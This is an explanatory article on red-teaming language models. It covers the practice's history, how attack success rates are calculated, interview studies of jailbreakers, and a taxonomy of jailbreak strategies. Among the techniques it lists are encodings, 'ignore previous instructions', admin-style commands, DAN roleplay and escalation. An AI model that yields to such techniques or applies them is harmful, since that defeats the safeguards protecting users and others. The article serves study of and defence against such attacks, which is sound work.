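# Strategies in red-teaming language models: the plans behind jailbreak attempts

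## Red-teaming a language model and the words used for it

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find its failures, so that people can know about them or fix them. The red-teamer writes messages to the model, called the target model, and tries to make it produce something its makers did not want, such as a slur, a leaked password or instructions for a crime. Some red-teamers are paid for this work, and many do it for fun.

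A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts which words come next in a text. It learns to do this in pre-training, from a very large collection of writing. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) describes two further stages before release. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on sample requests with fitting replies, so that it answers a question when it might otherwise just continue the text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies and the developers adjust it towards the ones people prefer. Safety training uses the same methods. If the samples and judgments favour declining a certain kind of request, a refusal becomes the likely reply. But the refusal is still a prediction based on the whole conversation so far, so another wording of the same request may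 get a different reply. A jailbreak is an attempt to exploit this by making the model give what its safety training taught it to refuse.

Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking but is distinct from it. *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), distinguishes a jailbreak, which goes against the model's own safety training, from an injection, which goes against the instructions of an application or its user. Injection works because the model does not reliably separate instructions from data. For example, a company might build a translation service by instructing a model to translate whatever the customer types, and a customer might type something that makes it write computer code instead. If the code is harmless, this is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the customer's text has overridden the company's instruction without breaking a safety rule. The survey's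 example of a jailbreak that is not an injection is the "grandma" exploit, in which the user asks the model to play a grandmother whose bedtime stories contain forbidden chemistry, and the model has no standing instructions to override.

An attacker can type an injection directly, or inject it indirectly by planting it in an email, web page or document that the model later processes for somebody else. A model with flawless refusals could still be vulnerable, because attackers mostly use injections to request things a model would have no reason to refuse.

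### From war games to chat windows

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours used in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The formal name *red team* came later. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's use of it to as early as the 1960s, when the red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union.

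A memorandum from the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, illustrates what a red team of the time did. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) describes three games about imaginary European crises. In the first, a RED team of five played the Soviet Union, a BLUE team played the United States and Norway, and a CONTROL team played every other country and ruled on what would have happened. Over two afternoons, the teams planned in separate rooms, then came back and revealed their plans to one another. RED's job was to make decisions as an opponent might, not to break into anything. Averch and Lavin acknowledged that their games had "poor predictive qualities", but valued them for raising questions and hypotheses that other methods could then test. Red-teaming a language model is similarly better at showing that something can go wrong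 than at showing how often it will.

According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams in computer security in the 1980s, using independent evaluators to simulate attacks on classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" for similar work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) used the term in this sense, for exercises in which security experts or an organisation's own members attack its systems within limits that prevent lasting damage, and proposed such exercises for AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what Majumdar and colleagues call the largest AI red-teaming exercise to that point.

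Researchers disagree about how much of the older practice survived the move to AI. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) finds that the term's meaning is still unclear because the practice is still taking shape. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has narrowed from questioning a whole plan, including whether anyone should carry it out, to mostly looking for flaws in a finished model. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) want AI red teams to rejoin their colleagues in computer security, arguing that a real attacker targets the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is a model. In the review they draw on, all 99 papers on AI red teams reported an attack on an AI component, while none of the 69 papers on security red teams did.

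Sinha and colleagues reject the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software and needs red-teaming of its own, but they concede a good deal to it. An ordinary software flaw tends to come from an isolated mistake, and a small change to the code often repairs it. It is often hard to say why a model fails, and many of the best-known weaknesses have no known fix. A red-teamer who reports a successful jailbreak has therefore shown that a certain way of asking works, usually without identifying a line of code to correct, and the developers have to guess how many similar ways of asking also work.

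The other change was in who could attack. Researchers had long fooled image classifiers with alterations too small for a person to notice, and phone owners had jailbroken their handsets to install pirated software, but both took specialised knowledge. Inie, Stray and Derczynski make this point in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), a study based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. An attacker using a chat window only has to write, and anybody who can read the reply can form a view of whether the attack worked. Inie and colleagues call this the first time in history that people could hack computers in natural language. The nearest precedent is probably the confidence trick, and they note that many successful attacks look like manipulation of a person.

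Ordinary language also makes the number of possible attacks very large. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 100,000^50, or 10^250, different texts of 50 tokens. No person or program can try more than a negligible fraction of them. Strategies are worth studying because an attacker needs some idea of where to look.

### Motivation, goal, strategy, technique

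Inie and colleagues distinguish between several things that the word "jailbreak" tends to blur. A *motivation* is the accumulated experience that makes a red-teamer want to reach some goal, and it may amount to curiosity, fun, worry about harm, or a salary. A *goal* is a result that one can work towards and measure. A hobbyist and a paid tester can have the same goal but quite different motivations.

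Their definition of *strategy* starts from the military sense, which covers why and when to approach a task as well as how, but they admit that their interviewees rarely planned so carefully. They therefore use the word for a high-level plan to reach a goal, which can be carried out in many ways. A *technique* is one of those ways, a concrete move in the conversation. Other researchers draw this line elsewhere or speak of "tactics".

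Suppose a red-teamer's goal is to learn whether a model stereotypes people from a particular region. If she simply asks the model whether it is prejudiced, it will most likely deny it politely, so she needs a plan.

Inie and colleagues describe a strategy they call Socratic questioning, which includes two techniques. The red-teamer takes a neutral, slightly naive tone and refers to a social group only indirectly, to bring out bias that the model has absorbed from its training data.

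- *Identity characteristics*: she mentions a festival or a landmark that people associate with the region, asks for a description of a family who live nearby, and notes which traits the model adds unprompted.
- *Social hierarchies*: she names no group. She asks for a story with a judge and a pickpocket in it, and looks at where each of them turns out to come from.

Another plan is to switch genres by asking for the material in a form with its own conventions. The interviewees used this for other purposes, but it also suits the present goal.

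- *Poetry*: she asks for some light verse about a traveller from the region.
- *Forum posts*: she asks for the kind of post that somebody might write after new neighbours from the region have moved in.

If she now asks for a song in place of the verse, she has changed her technique and kept her strategy. The difference has practical consequences. Techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies, as Inie and colleagues observe, and one can see why: developers who train a model to be careful with verse have done nothing about forum posts, and the plan of switching genres survives. Sinha and colleagues give related advice to security teams, which is to record a flaw that nobody can patch as a class and each particular attack on it as a separate entry. (Their classes sort weaknesses in the system, though, where a strategy belongs to the attacker.)

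A single message can use several strategies or techniques. A poem about a family at the festival uses both strategies, and *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, NVIDIA's account of the interview study, notes that one input may draw on several techniques. The number of messages is therefore not a reliable measure of how many strategies were used.

The example also shows that goals differ in how much evidence they need. If the goal had been to extract a password, one success would be enough, since, as NVIDIA puts it, a failure seen once is a possible failure. One story about a pickpocket from the region isn't enough to show a stereotype, because the character had to come from some region. The red-teamer needs many stories and a comparison with other regions.

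### Attack success rate

Most experiments on jailbreaks report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or goals that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program or another language model. Some experiments calculate the rate per attempt and others per goal, a difference that readers easily miss. The per-attempt rate is the number of successful attempts divided by the number of all attempts. The per-goal rate is the number of goals that the attacker reached at least once divided by the number of goals tried.

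The success rate per attempt can differ widely from the success rate per goal, which counts a goal as reached if any attempt at it succeeds. If a red team makes ten attempts at each of ten goals and 12 of the 100 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 12%. If ten of those successes are on one goal and two on another, the rate per goal is 20%. If every goal has at least one success, it is 100%. A report on the same 100 attempts could therefore sound reassuring or alarming, depending on which rate it gives.

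Repetition matters because a model's replies vary. Most chat systems pick each next word partly at random, so the same message can fail on Monday and work on Tuesday with nothing changed in between. Let each attempt succeed with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, all of *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and therefore

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

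An attack that works on only 12% of attempts is still likely to succeed for someone willing to repeat it. With *p* = 0.12 and *k* = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%. With 24 attempts it passes 95%. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described red-teamers who regenerate a reply a hundred times, get 12 toxic ones and conclude that the model is "12% toxic". That figure applies only to that prompt, on that model, with those settings. Another prompt might have given 0% or 90%.

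The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p* is the same for each. Sending the same message repeatedly, each time in a new conversation with an unchanged model, nearly meets these assumptions. They don't hold for retries within one conversation, because the model predicts its reply from text that includes its earlier refusals. They also don't hold when a person learns from each failure, because the chance of success presumably rises with each attempt.

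Pooled figures are the most likely to mislead. Suppose the 12% comes from a hundred different messages, of which 12 always work and 88 never do. Sending the same message ten times then gains the attacker nothing, and the chance of success with a randomly chosen message stays at 12% instead of rising to 72%. Real collections fall between this extreme and one where every message has the same *p*. Whenever *p* differs between messages, applying the formula to the average overstates the chance that repeating a randomly chosen message will succeed. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two prompt-injection competitions reached their objective. That is a rate per attempt, pooled over many different texts, so the formula can't reliably convert it into an estimate of how soon a determined attacker gets through.

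The judge's errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, ten failed attempts at a goal will produce at least one false success almost 10% of the time. When many attempts are allowed, an error-prone judge therefore distorts the success rate per goal more than the rate per attempt.

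## What red-teamers say they are trying to achieve

To calculate an attack success rate, researchers must first decide what counts as success, and that depends on what the red-teamer wanted. Inie and colleagues asked red-teamers about their goals within weeks of ChatGPT's release, although the journal PLOS ONE only published their study in January 2025. Two later groups of researchers interviewed people who red-team models for a research degree or a salary. The answers differ a good deal, partly because the interviewees do different work and partly because the groups found them in different ways.

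### Twenty-eight conversations

Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. They began with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, mainly on Twitter, Discord and Slack (purposive sampling), and asked each of them to suggest others (snowball sampling). They stopped at 28 people because the later interviews added little to the categories they had already formed. The interviewees included employees of Microsoft and Google, eight people with doctorates, an artist, a game designer and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

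The recordings total 1,603 minutes, a little under an hour per person. The interviewers kept their questions flexible and explained the study's aims only at the end. After the first interview, they also began asking people to share their screens and attack a model live while thinking aloud. This was a good decision, because an experienced attacker does many things out of habit and may not think to mention them.

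The researchers analysed the transcripts by attaching short labels, or tags, to passages that seemed relevant. Two of them tagged three interviews together, then invited one of those interviewees, evidently Jonathan Stray, whom the acknowledgements list as a participant, to join as an analyst and author. The three divided up the next ten interviews, tagged two more together, and left the last 13 to Inie. They had 265 overlapping tags on more than 2,000 passages, which they sorted into 16 categories, with some tags left over. They then reworked the most important categories into a model.

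The method is called *grounded theory*, and sociologists use it for subjects that do not yet have a theory to test. The researcher builds categories from the material and relates them all to one central phenomenon, which here is red-teaming. In the model, motivations and goals lead to red-teaming, and the twelve strategies are what people do in response. The online community and note-keeping habits influence which strategies people use. The model also includes consequences, such as developers fixing the vulnerabilities that red-teamers publicise.

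Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counts because a grounded theory is meant to identify categories and how they fit together, not how common they are. They argue that thoughts and feelings don't come in countable units, and that a way of attacking models is a real method even if only one person uses it. They do give rough numbers for their terms: "most" means more than 14 interviewees, "many" or "several" means 7 to 13, "some" means four to six and "few" means two or three. So when they write that most interviewees red-teamed for fun, they mean that at least 15 of the 28 said so. It doesn't follow that most red-teamers do it for fun, or even that the remaining interviewees didn't, since the interviews were loosely structured and the subject may not have come up in all of them.

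### Five characteristics

Only four of the 28 interviewees used the term "red teaming" for what they did. Six called it prompt engineering, and the interviewees gave at least 18 rarer names, including scrying and spellcasting. The researchers chose "LLM red teaming" themselves and justify it with five characteristics.

Red-teaming is *limit-seeking*. One interviewee explained that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red-teaming means getting it to do something you want and its creators don't. The most common metaphor was a fortress with walls to get around. The activity is also *non-malicious*, since the interviewees had no wish to hurt anyone or break the law, and *manual*, since people write the attacks themselves. It is a *team effort* in a loose sense, because people borrowed and altered one another's prompts without ever formally joining a team. One man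 was anxious to make clear that most of the examples in his blog post were other people's work. Red-teamers also have an *alchemist mindset*, in that they mixed ingredients without knowing why they worked and waited to see what happened. An interviewee who liked to call prompts spells thought that the habit stopped him from believing his own explanations.

Several of these characteristics follow from how Inie and colleagues set up the study. Their definition of red-teaming includes sharing results with peers for the benefit of developers and the public, and they recruited people who were already posting their attacks openly. Somebody who quietly used a jailbreak to write fraudulent emails would have met neither condition. They acknowledge this, and also that nobody was likely to confess a crime to them. Because "non-malicious" is a limit they set on whom they studied, the study can't be used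 to estimate how many jailbreakers mean harm.

"Manual" and "limit-seeking" have the same problem, because the study excluded automated attacks from the start and left out most ordinary uses of the models. Snowball sampling among people who post in the same places also tends to produce a sample of people who borrow from each other. The alchemist mindset is the characteristic that the interviews could most easily have contradicted. But the man who liked to talk of spells had picked up that vocabulary in Twitter group chats, so it may have been one group's slang.

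### Motivations and goals

Psychologists call a motivation intrinsic if a person does something because the activity itself interests or pleases them, and extrinsic if they do it for something else, such as a reward. Most interviewees were mainly intrinsically motivated and attacked models in their own time. Inie and colleagues list three intrinsic motivations.

The first is curiosity. One man described starting with an idle question about whether a model would do something, then spending an hour or two on trial and error in a kind of trance. Most also did it for fun. One interviewee couldn't get a model to write a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from Tolkien's novels, and a character called Drax, so he asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their feelings. The attack would count as a failure in any success rate, but he was delighted with the story and found it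 funnier than the fight would have been.

Many were also worried about harm. One of them wanted people to understand that the head of OpenAI did not have the technology under control, and that a clever opponent could break its safeguards immediately. He cared very little whether a model produced racist remarks, but he did care whether developers could stop a model from doing something when they tried. A colleague concerned about racism might have run the same attack and reported the same slur as evidence of a different problem.

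Classing this worry as intrinsic is odd, because someone who attacks a model to warn the public has a goal beyond the attack itself. In practice, the distinction seems to be whether people expect something from others in return. The extrinsic motivations are professional and social. Some interviewees earned a salary for red-teaming or hoped it would get them a job, and many mentioned the credit they received online. About 100,000 people saw one man's post of a hip-hop song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of Chaucer.

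Inie and colleagues group the interviewees' goals into three kinds:

- *Games* have an objective that the player knows beforehand, such as getting the model to explain how to make methamphetamine, how to raise the dead or how to turn the world into paper clips. One interviewee set such challenges for his friends and family.
- *Content* is something to share, such as a social media post, a blog article or a piece of performance art.
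- *Discovering risks* is the traditional aim of a red team. The risks that interviewees had in mind were security holes (a leaked password, say), bias, toxic language and untruthfulness.

These kinds of goal overlap, since a player who wins the methamphetamine game has also found a risk and may well post a screenshot of it. Knowing which goal came first still helps, because people choose their strategies to suit it. One interviewee said he was "full of ideas" when he had an actual goal, and thought the hard part of using a model was knowing what you wanted from it.

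### When an attack has worked

The professionals in the study were looking for *failure modes*, or ways a model goes wrong, while many of the hobbyists wanted the model to obey. The study's title, *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, alludes to the second goal, in which the first messages call up a character or a scene and the later ones make it do what the attacker wants. If a red-teamer asks for a burglary plan and the model replies with a stream of abuse, a professional has found a failure mode to report, but a hobbyist who wanted obedience has failed.

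Most attacks also have no natural end. Except for the professionals, most interviewees spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each one and stopped when the output seemed good enough. Some goals are also hard to check. If an attacker tries to extract the system prompt (the hidden instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the model may make up a plausible one. Some interviewees therefore ran the model themselves with their own system prompt. One of them included an answer that the model must never reveal, and could then see for certain whether an attack had extracted it. However, a commercial application may respond differently from a home-made one.

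### Who gets hurt

The interviewees mentioned many possible harms, although nobody had asked them for a list. Inie and colleagues sort these harms by whether the person writing the prompt is trying to get harmful content. They also distinguish the *actor*, who writes the prompt, from the *subject*, who receives the output. In a private chat, they are the same person.

| | The subject is the actor | The subject is someone else |
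|---|---|---|
| The actor seeks harmful content | Recipes for drugs, methods of tax evasion, cheating at homework | Automated hacking, phone scams, bullying on social media |
| The actor does not seek it | False information that the user relies on, encouragement of self-harm, violent content that reaches a child | Reinforced stereotypes, worse results for some groups of people |

The researchers avoid the word "victim" because someone who asks for help with tax evasion and gets it isn't really a victim of the model. They also count only the immediate recipient, so drug recipes appear in the left-hand column even though the drugs could harm people who take them later.

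These distinctions help show how much a successful attack matters. One interviewee said that coaxing a private chatbot into rudeness does little harm if nobody else sees it. The same kind of output had a target when people tricked social media chatbots into insulting others. The opposite case came from an interviewee who was testing a counselling model. He told it about ordinary problems, and it suggested that he kill himself. He had not tried to provoke it, so a real user could easily have received the same reply.

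The effort needed to get a harmful output from a model matters for some harms but not for others. Someone who goads a model for twenty turns until it produces a slur is unlikely to be shocked by it. A leaked password, however, is equally useful to a thief whether it took one message or twenty to get. Inie and colleagues still see a significant risk when a model gives away sensitive information after twenty turns, because nobody can predict when it will happen next.

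### Red-teaming as research

The hobbyists of 2022 chose their own goals, but many later red-teamers have taken theirs from datasets, which are ready-made collections of prompts or conversations for testing whether a model will produce something harmful. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries, 12 who had created such datasets and ten who had reused them. The researchers found 107 suitable people by searching public repositories, ranked them by downloads, citations and other signs of how popular their work was, and invited 76. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part.

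Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as *exploration*. They looked for efficient ways to search the enormous space of possible prompts, and judged their work by attack success rate, coverage of that space and the variety of successful prompts. The other two treated it as *classification*. They decided in advance what counted as bad output, such as hate speech or a reply that contradicts an earlier one, and measured their work with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are bad with the share of bad items that get flagged.

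Alvarado Garcia and colleagues explain this split by discipline. People trained in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, think in terms of search, and people trained in language processing think in terms of labels. The numbers support this only weakly. Fourteen interviewees described their expertise as language models or language processing, and only four as machine learning or reinforcement learning. Since only two interviewees didn't take the exploration view, at least 12 of the 14 must have taken it. Those two came from research on dialogue and hate speech, which fits the explanation, but discipline explains the other interviewees' views rather poorly.

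People's backgrounds influenced what they found worth doing. One interviewee who had worked in machine learning didn't much like research that consisted of rewriting prompts, because he felt it contributed little technically. Inie's hobbyists did roughly the same thing for fun. Others became interested after seeing jailbreaks on Reddit, after entering a competition, or because they wanted to check models against the European Union's AI Act. Several cared most about fixing the weaknesses afterwards.

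Explorers also need a definition of harm to know when their search has succeeded. Those who reused a dataset generally adopted its definition, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that they rarely questioned it. One man did, and removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known collection because he disagreed with its definition of a copyright violation. People who built their own dataset had to define harm themselves. One team that wanted to test models for prejudice against stigmatised groups collected stigmas from publications and by asking people. They kept only those that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States, so a model could pass their test and still repeat prejudices that are common elsewhere.

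Even with a definition, it could be difficult to say whether an attack had worked. If a model answers a question about bomb-making with made-up instructions, one judge may count a success because the model engaged with the request, while another may count a failure because nobody could build anything from the reply. The judges disagree about whether to measure obedience or danger, and two research groups that disagree in the same way will report different success rates for the same replies. An expert could establish whether the instructions would work, but none of the 22 reported collaborating on red-teaming with anyone outside computer science.

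### Red-teaming as a job

Employers can narrow the goal further. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with red-teamers. Those at outsourcing firms described themselves as stand-ins for malicious hackers. Employees of technology companies were more inclined to see the work as evaluating how the system and its users respond. University researchers worked more systematically and had more explicit ethical aims.

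Some of the employees had very little say in what they looked for. One checked whether his social media company's comment-writing bot used any words from a list, and his team discussed only the words it was assigned. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion. He or she wrote prompts to see whether the bot would reproduce them. It is debatable whether this is safety testing or censorship, but either way a harmful reply does not count as a finding unless it contains a listed word.

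Other employers did not want the red team to succeed. On the fifth day of one exercise, a manager hinted that the team should let the defenders (the blue team) win, because this would save trouble later. Another team produced false warnings of weather disasters, and its managers first thought the material might make good publicity but later furiously ordered the team to stop. Ren and colleagues attribute much of this to timing. Red-teaming usually came after the developers had built the product, when a serious flaw meant expensive changes or a delayed release. If such a company reports few successful attacks, its report is therefore weak evidence that its model is safe.

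The red-teamers gave vague and inconsistent answers when the interviewers asked whom they were trying to protect. One named gullible people, another teenagers, and a third only the customers of her company's shopping platform. Employers can also set goals through written instructions, and *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines what difference the wording makes.

### People the interviews missed

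All three studies relied on self-reports. The live demonstrations in the first study provide a partial check, since a person who claims to use a technique can be asked to show it. But a demonstration can't confirm a motive, and people may overstate curiosity and public spirit to make a good impression on a researcher.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) offers a partial check, with a survey of about 900 people. Of the whole sample, 14.2% had jailbroken a chatbot to explore its capabilities and boundaries, 13.4% for entertainment and 13.2% to get specific information. (Respondents could give more than one reason.) These are also self-reports, but they suggest that fun is less dominant among ordinary users than among the enthusiasts of 2022. The people who wanted information hardly figure in the earlier study. Inie and colleagues'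 definition of red-teaming excludes anyone who gets the answer and keeps it to himself, whether he wanted it for a crime or for a novel.

They also interviewed a very small circle. One interviewee thought that at most a dozen people were actively experimenting on Twitter. When new interviews in such a small group stop adding categories, the researchers have probably covered that group's goals, but another group might have different ones. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations with a social chatbot that users had posted on a Korean forum. Some of these users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, much like the English-speaking hobbyists. Others tried to "tame" it or start an intimate sexual conversation, and seeking intimacy doesn't fit easily under games, content or the discovery of risks.

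Women are scarce in the interviews. Inie and colleagues approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to take part. They suggest that the small number of women may reflect a weaker interest in tinkering with technology, but leave that question for others to investigate. The survey also suggests that fewer women jailbreak, though the gap is smaller, with women making up 26% of the jailbreakers and 42.2% of the whole sample. In paid work, interest may have little to do with who does the testing. Ren and colleagues spoke to only two women, one of whom said her managers had gradually moved women into testing pornographic output after men had complained about its effects on them or left.

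## The strategies red-teamers describe and the techniques under them

Inie and colleagues studied how their 28 interviewees tried to get what they wanted from a model, and sorted the approaches into twelve strategies in five categories. In PsyPost's *LLM red teamers*, Inie contrasts the study with the hundreds of papers that appeared in the year or two after ChatGPT's release, each meant to show that a single jailbreak worked. Security staff could not keep up with them all. Her group asked people who were good at jailbreaking what they did and why.

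Red-teamers' explanations of why a technique works need more caution than their accounts of what they did, because an attacker can see that the model complied but has to guess the reason. One man explained how he thought a change of context got requests past a model's filter, then added that he didn't know whether he was right. His doubt appears in the preprint that Inie and colleagues posted in November 2023, but not in the published version.

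### From interview passages to a list

The researchers first tagged passages in the transcripts with various words, including strategy, method, tactic and tool. This gave them 190 passages about strategies and 134 about tools. They reread all of these, noted similarities and differences between the approaches, and compared the result with their interview notes. Then they listed names for the approaches, sorted them into specific techniques and higher-level strategies, and checked their descriptions against the passages.

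Inie and colleagues mostly kept the interviewees' names for the techniques but named the strategies and categories themselves, so someone who had used "re-storying" might not have recognised the word. They also decided which level each approach belonged on. Their original tags, which they print in full, include "strategy: distraction" and "strategy: give examples", both of which ended up as techniques. Another tag, "strategy = goal", suggests that strategies and goals weren't always easy to separate either. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI that has adopted the list, still writes that a strategy may involve a specific goal, such as exposing biases.

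| Category | Strategy | Plan | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encode | Move the request or the reply out of ordinary prose | iPython, Base64, ROT13, SQL, matrices, transformer translatable tokens, stop sequences |
| Language | Prompt injection | Override the instructions that come before the user's text | Ignore previous instructions, strong arm attack, stop sequences |
| Language | Stylizing | Keep the request and change its manner | Formal language, servile language, synonymous language, capitalizing, giving examples |
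| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation | Talk the model round as one might a person | Distraction, escalating, reverse psychology |
| Rhetoric | Socratic questioning | Hint at a social group and see what the model adds | Identity characteristics, social hierarchies |
| Possible worlds | Emulations | Have the model imitate a machine without restrictions | Unreal computing |
| Possible worlds | World building | Set the request in a world where it is acceptable | Opposite world, scenarios |
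| Fictionalizing | Switching genres | Ask for the material in a form with its own conventions | Poetry, games, forum posts |
| Fictionalizing | Re-storying | Continue an existing story so that the obstacle disappears | Goal hijacking |
| Fictionalizing | Roleplaying | Give the attacker or the model a role | Claiming authority, DAN (Do Anything Now), personas |
| Stratagems | Scattershot | Try again under slightly different conditions | Regenerating the response, clean slate, changing temperature |
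| Stratagems | Meta-prompting | Ask the model to help with the attack | Perspective-shifting, asking for examples |

Inie and colleagues count 35 techniques, but their list of 35 includes "stop sequences" twice, so it has 34 different techniques. The preprint also included a "surprise attack" that the researchers later dropped, so it had 36 entries and 35 different techniques.

The exact number of techniques matters little because some entries are much broader than others. Base64 and ROT13 have separate entries, though both are encodings that carry out the same idea. "Scenarios" has only one entry, although many interviewees described making them and the settings ranged from ancient Rome to a software test. So a strategy with seven techniques is not necessarily more popular or more varied than one with two. The researchers say the list covers everything they documented in these interviews,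 but not every possible strategy, and they expected many of the entries to be out of date by the time anyone read them.

### Changing the language

Language strategies change the language of the prompt, which Inie and colleagues compare to a person switching from English to Swahili. (The one example that involves translation between human languages ended up under rhetoric.)

*Code and encode* replaces prose with code or some other notation. One interviewee mentioned two simple encodings as ways past a model's restrictions: Base64 and ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet. Another asked for a database table and left the model to fill it with crimes. Encoding presumably helped because encoded requests didn't look like the plain English ones that safety training had taught the model to refuse. The strategy suits someone who wants a specific piece of content,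 such as the answer in one of the forbidden-recipe games. It is less useful for finding out how a model treats ordinary users, because few of them encode their requests.

The man who used iPython, a program for running Python code interactively, prompted GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to answer as if it could consult the program. He chose iPython because it is well documented and its use is clear. He said the technique overcame many of GPT-3's limitations, by which he probably meant things it did badly more than things it refused to do. Several other techniques on the list are just as useful to people who are not attacking a model.

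Some of the code techniques more directly exploit how the model works. For example, a few unusual tokens can make a model behave strangely. One interviewee expected attackers to eventually give up English for precise instructions that confuse models in unpredictable ways.

People who used *prompt injection* had a clear idea of why it worked. One man traced it to the missing separation between instructions and data, and called the resulting security hole "currently unfixable". The strategy suits the search for such holes in finished applications. When someone showed him a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories, he explained the attack to them, they tried it, and the site began to produce pictures of people being beheaded. He wanted to persuade developers that, without a fix, there were applications they should not build.

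The best-known technique is to tell the model to disregard what it has read so far. In the "strong arm attack", the user gives a command as if he were the system's administrator. The interviewee who described it used it against a content filter, which makes it a jailbreak by the usual distinction. A stop sequence marks the end of a text for the software, and an attacker who types one may get the model to treat the rest of his message as a new instruction. Stop sequences are listed twice because they are a form of code and can also be used for injection.

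Prompt injection fits awkwardly among the language strategies, because the reasons given for putting it there have little to do with writing in a particular language, such as Swahili. In 2023, Inie and colleagues put it there because the attacker must fit the wording to the particular model and prompt. The published version keeps it there but cites the trusted input that comes from the system's back end.

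*Stylizing* changes how a request is made without changing what it asks for. It is the only strategy that Inie and colleagues say all the interviewees described in some version. One interviewee wrote as a professor of strategy might write to a student, with correct spelling and capitals, and was sure that such details mattered. Another used servile words such as "gladly". A third tried every synonym he could think of, and a fourth claimed that giving the model a few examples to continue would fix the problem 90% of the time. Stylizing suits almost any goal because it doesn't depend on what the request is. That also makes it a poor sign of red-teaming, since someone who wants a good summary of a contract may do the same.

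### Talking the model round

In *persuasion and manipulation*, the red-teamer uses the methods people use to get each other to do things. One interviewee pictured the reader of his prompts as a diligent person with perhaps a high-school education, who may not ask questions and will always try their best with the directions they have. He looked for problems in each reply and traced them to the instruction that had caused them.

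Escalation is probably the easiest technique to recognise. A man who played the paper-clip game began by asking how to get more paper clips, and the model advised him to build a factory. He then asked about a thousand tons, then a million. The model usually explained how to convert all matter on Earth into paper clips only after he had pressed hard for more. Inie and colleagues describe this as getting the model to agree to a small part of an argument and adding a little in each turn, and they compare it to the foot-in-the-door persuasion technique. Escalation suits requests that come in degrees, such as advice that gets more extreme or a text that gets nastier. A password is harder to extract this way, because there is no obviously harmless part of it to ask for first.

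Distraction means giving the model another task, such as a translation, so that it produces the forbidden material while doing that task. One red-teamer, who doubted his own theory, thought that a model attaches itself to a context and that a new context brings different priorities. The published version adds the "grandma" exploit as an example of distraction, though asking the model to play somebody's dead grandmother could just as well be classed as roleplaying.

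The name "reverse psychology" fits its technique even more loosely. The phrase normally means getting people to do something by urging the opposite, but the interviewee behind this entry had simply told the model that he was trying to do the right thing. He wondered whether that might be reverse psychology and said it seemed to have worked. The researchers kept the interviewees' words for techniques, so his guess became the name.

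*Socratic questioning* means probing indirectly for stereotypes, as in the earlier example about people from one region. Its users thought it worked because the bias is already in the training data and only has to be prompted. Inie and colleagues define no other strategy partly by its goal, which here is to expose bias. Someone who asked the same kind of indirect questions to get a list of crimes would be using the same techniques, but it isn't clear that the study would call the strategy Socratic.

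### Imaginary machines, worlds and characters

The possible-worlds strategies describe a setting with different ethics or physics. In an *emulation*, the model imitates a machine. In "unreal computing", the user has the model imitate a Linux computer and then asks for programs or web pages that don't exist, which the model makes up. The interviewee who explained it thought an unreal computer had no restrictions and was much better than a real one, because if an imaginary tool had a bug, he could tell it that the bug no longer existed. The strategy suits people who want a whole document on a forbidden theme or who enjoy exploring, since each invented page can lead to another.

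*World building* puts the request in a setting where it would be right, or at least normal. One interviewee suggested a Roman gladiator fight, in which a model might write about killing opponents. Others described an emergency in which someone would get hurt unless the model helped, and one asked what a "goody two-shoes" character would do in an opposite world. The setting could also be mundane, such as a training mode in which the usual safety rules are off. One interviewee thought many of these attacks came down to finding an innocuous context for whatever the attacker wanted. World building therefore suits content such as violence, which is acceptable in some circumstances but not others. For the same reason, a successful attack doesn't always show a failure in the model, which may have done nothing wrong by writing a bloody scene for a story about gladiators.

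Fictionalizing is supposed to be less sweeping than the possible worlds strategy. Red-teamers use genres and people that already exist, usually assuming that the training data contains plenty of text about them. The two strategies are hard to separate, because Inie and colleagues describe world building as setting a fictional scene, and the gladiator fight is a familiar genre.

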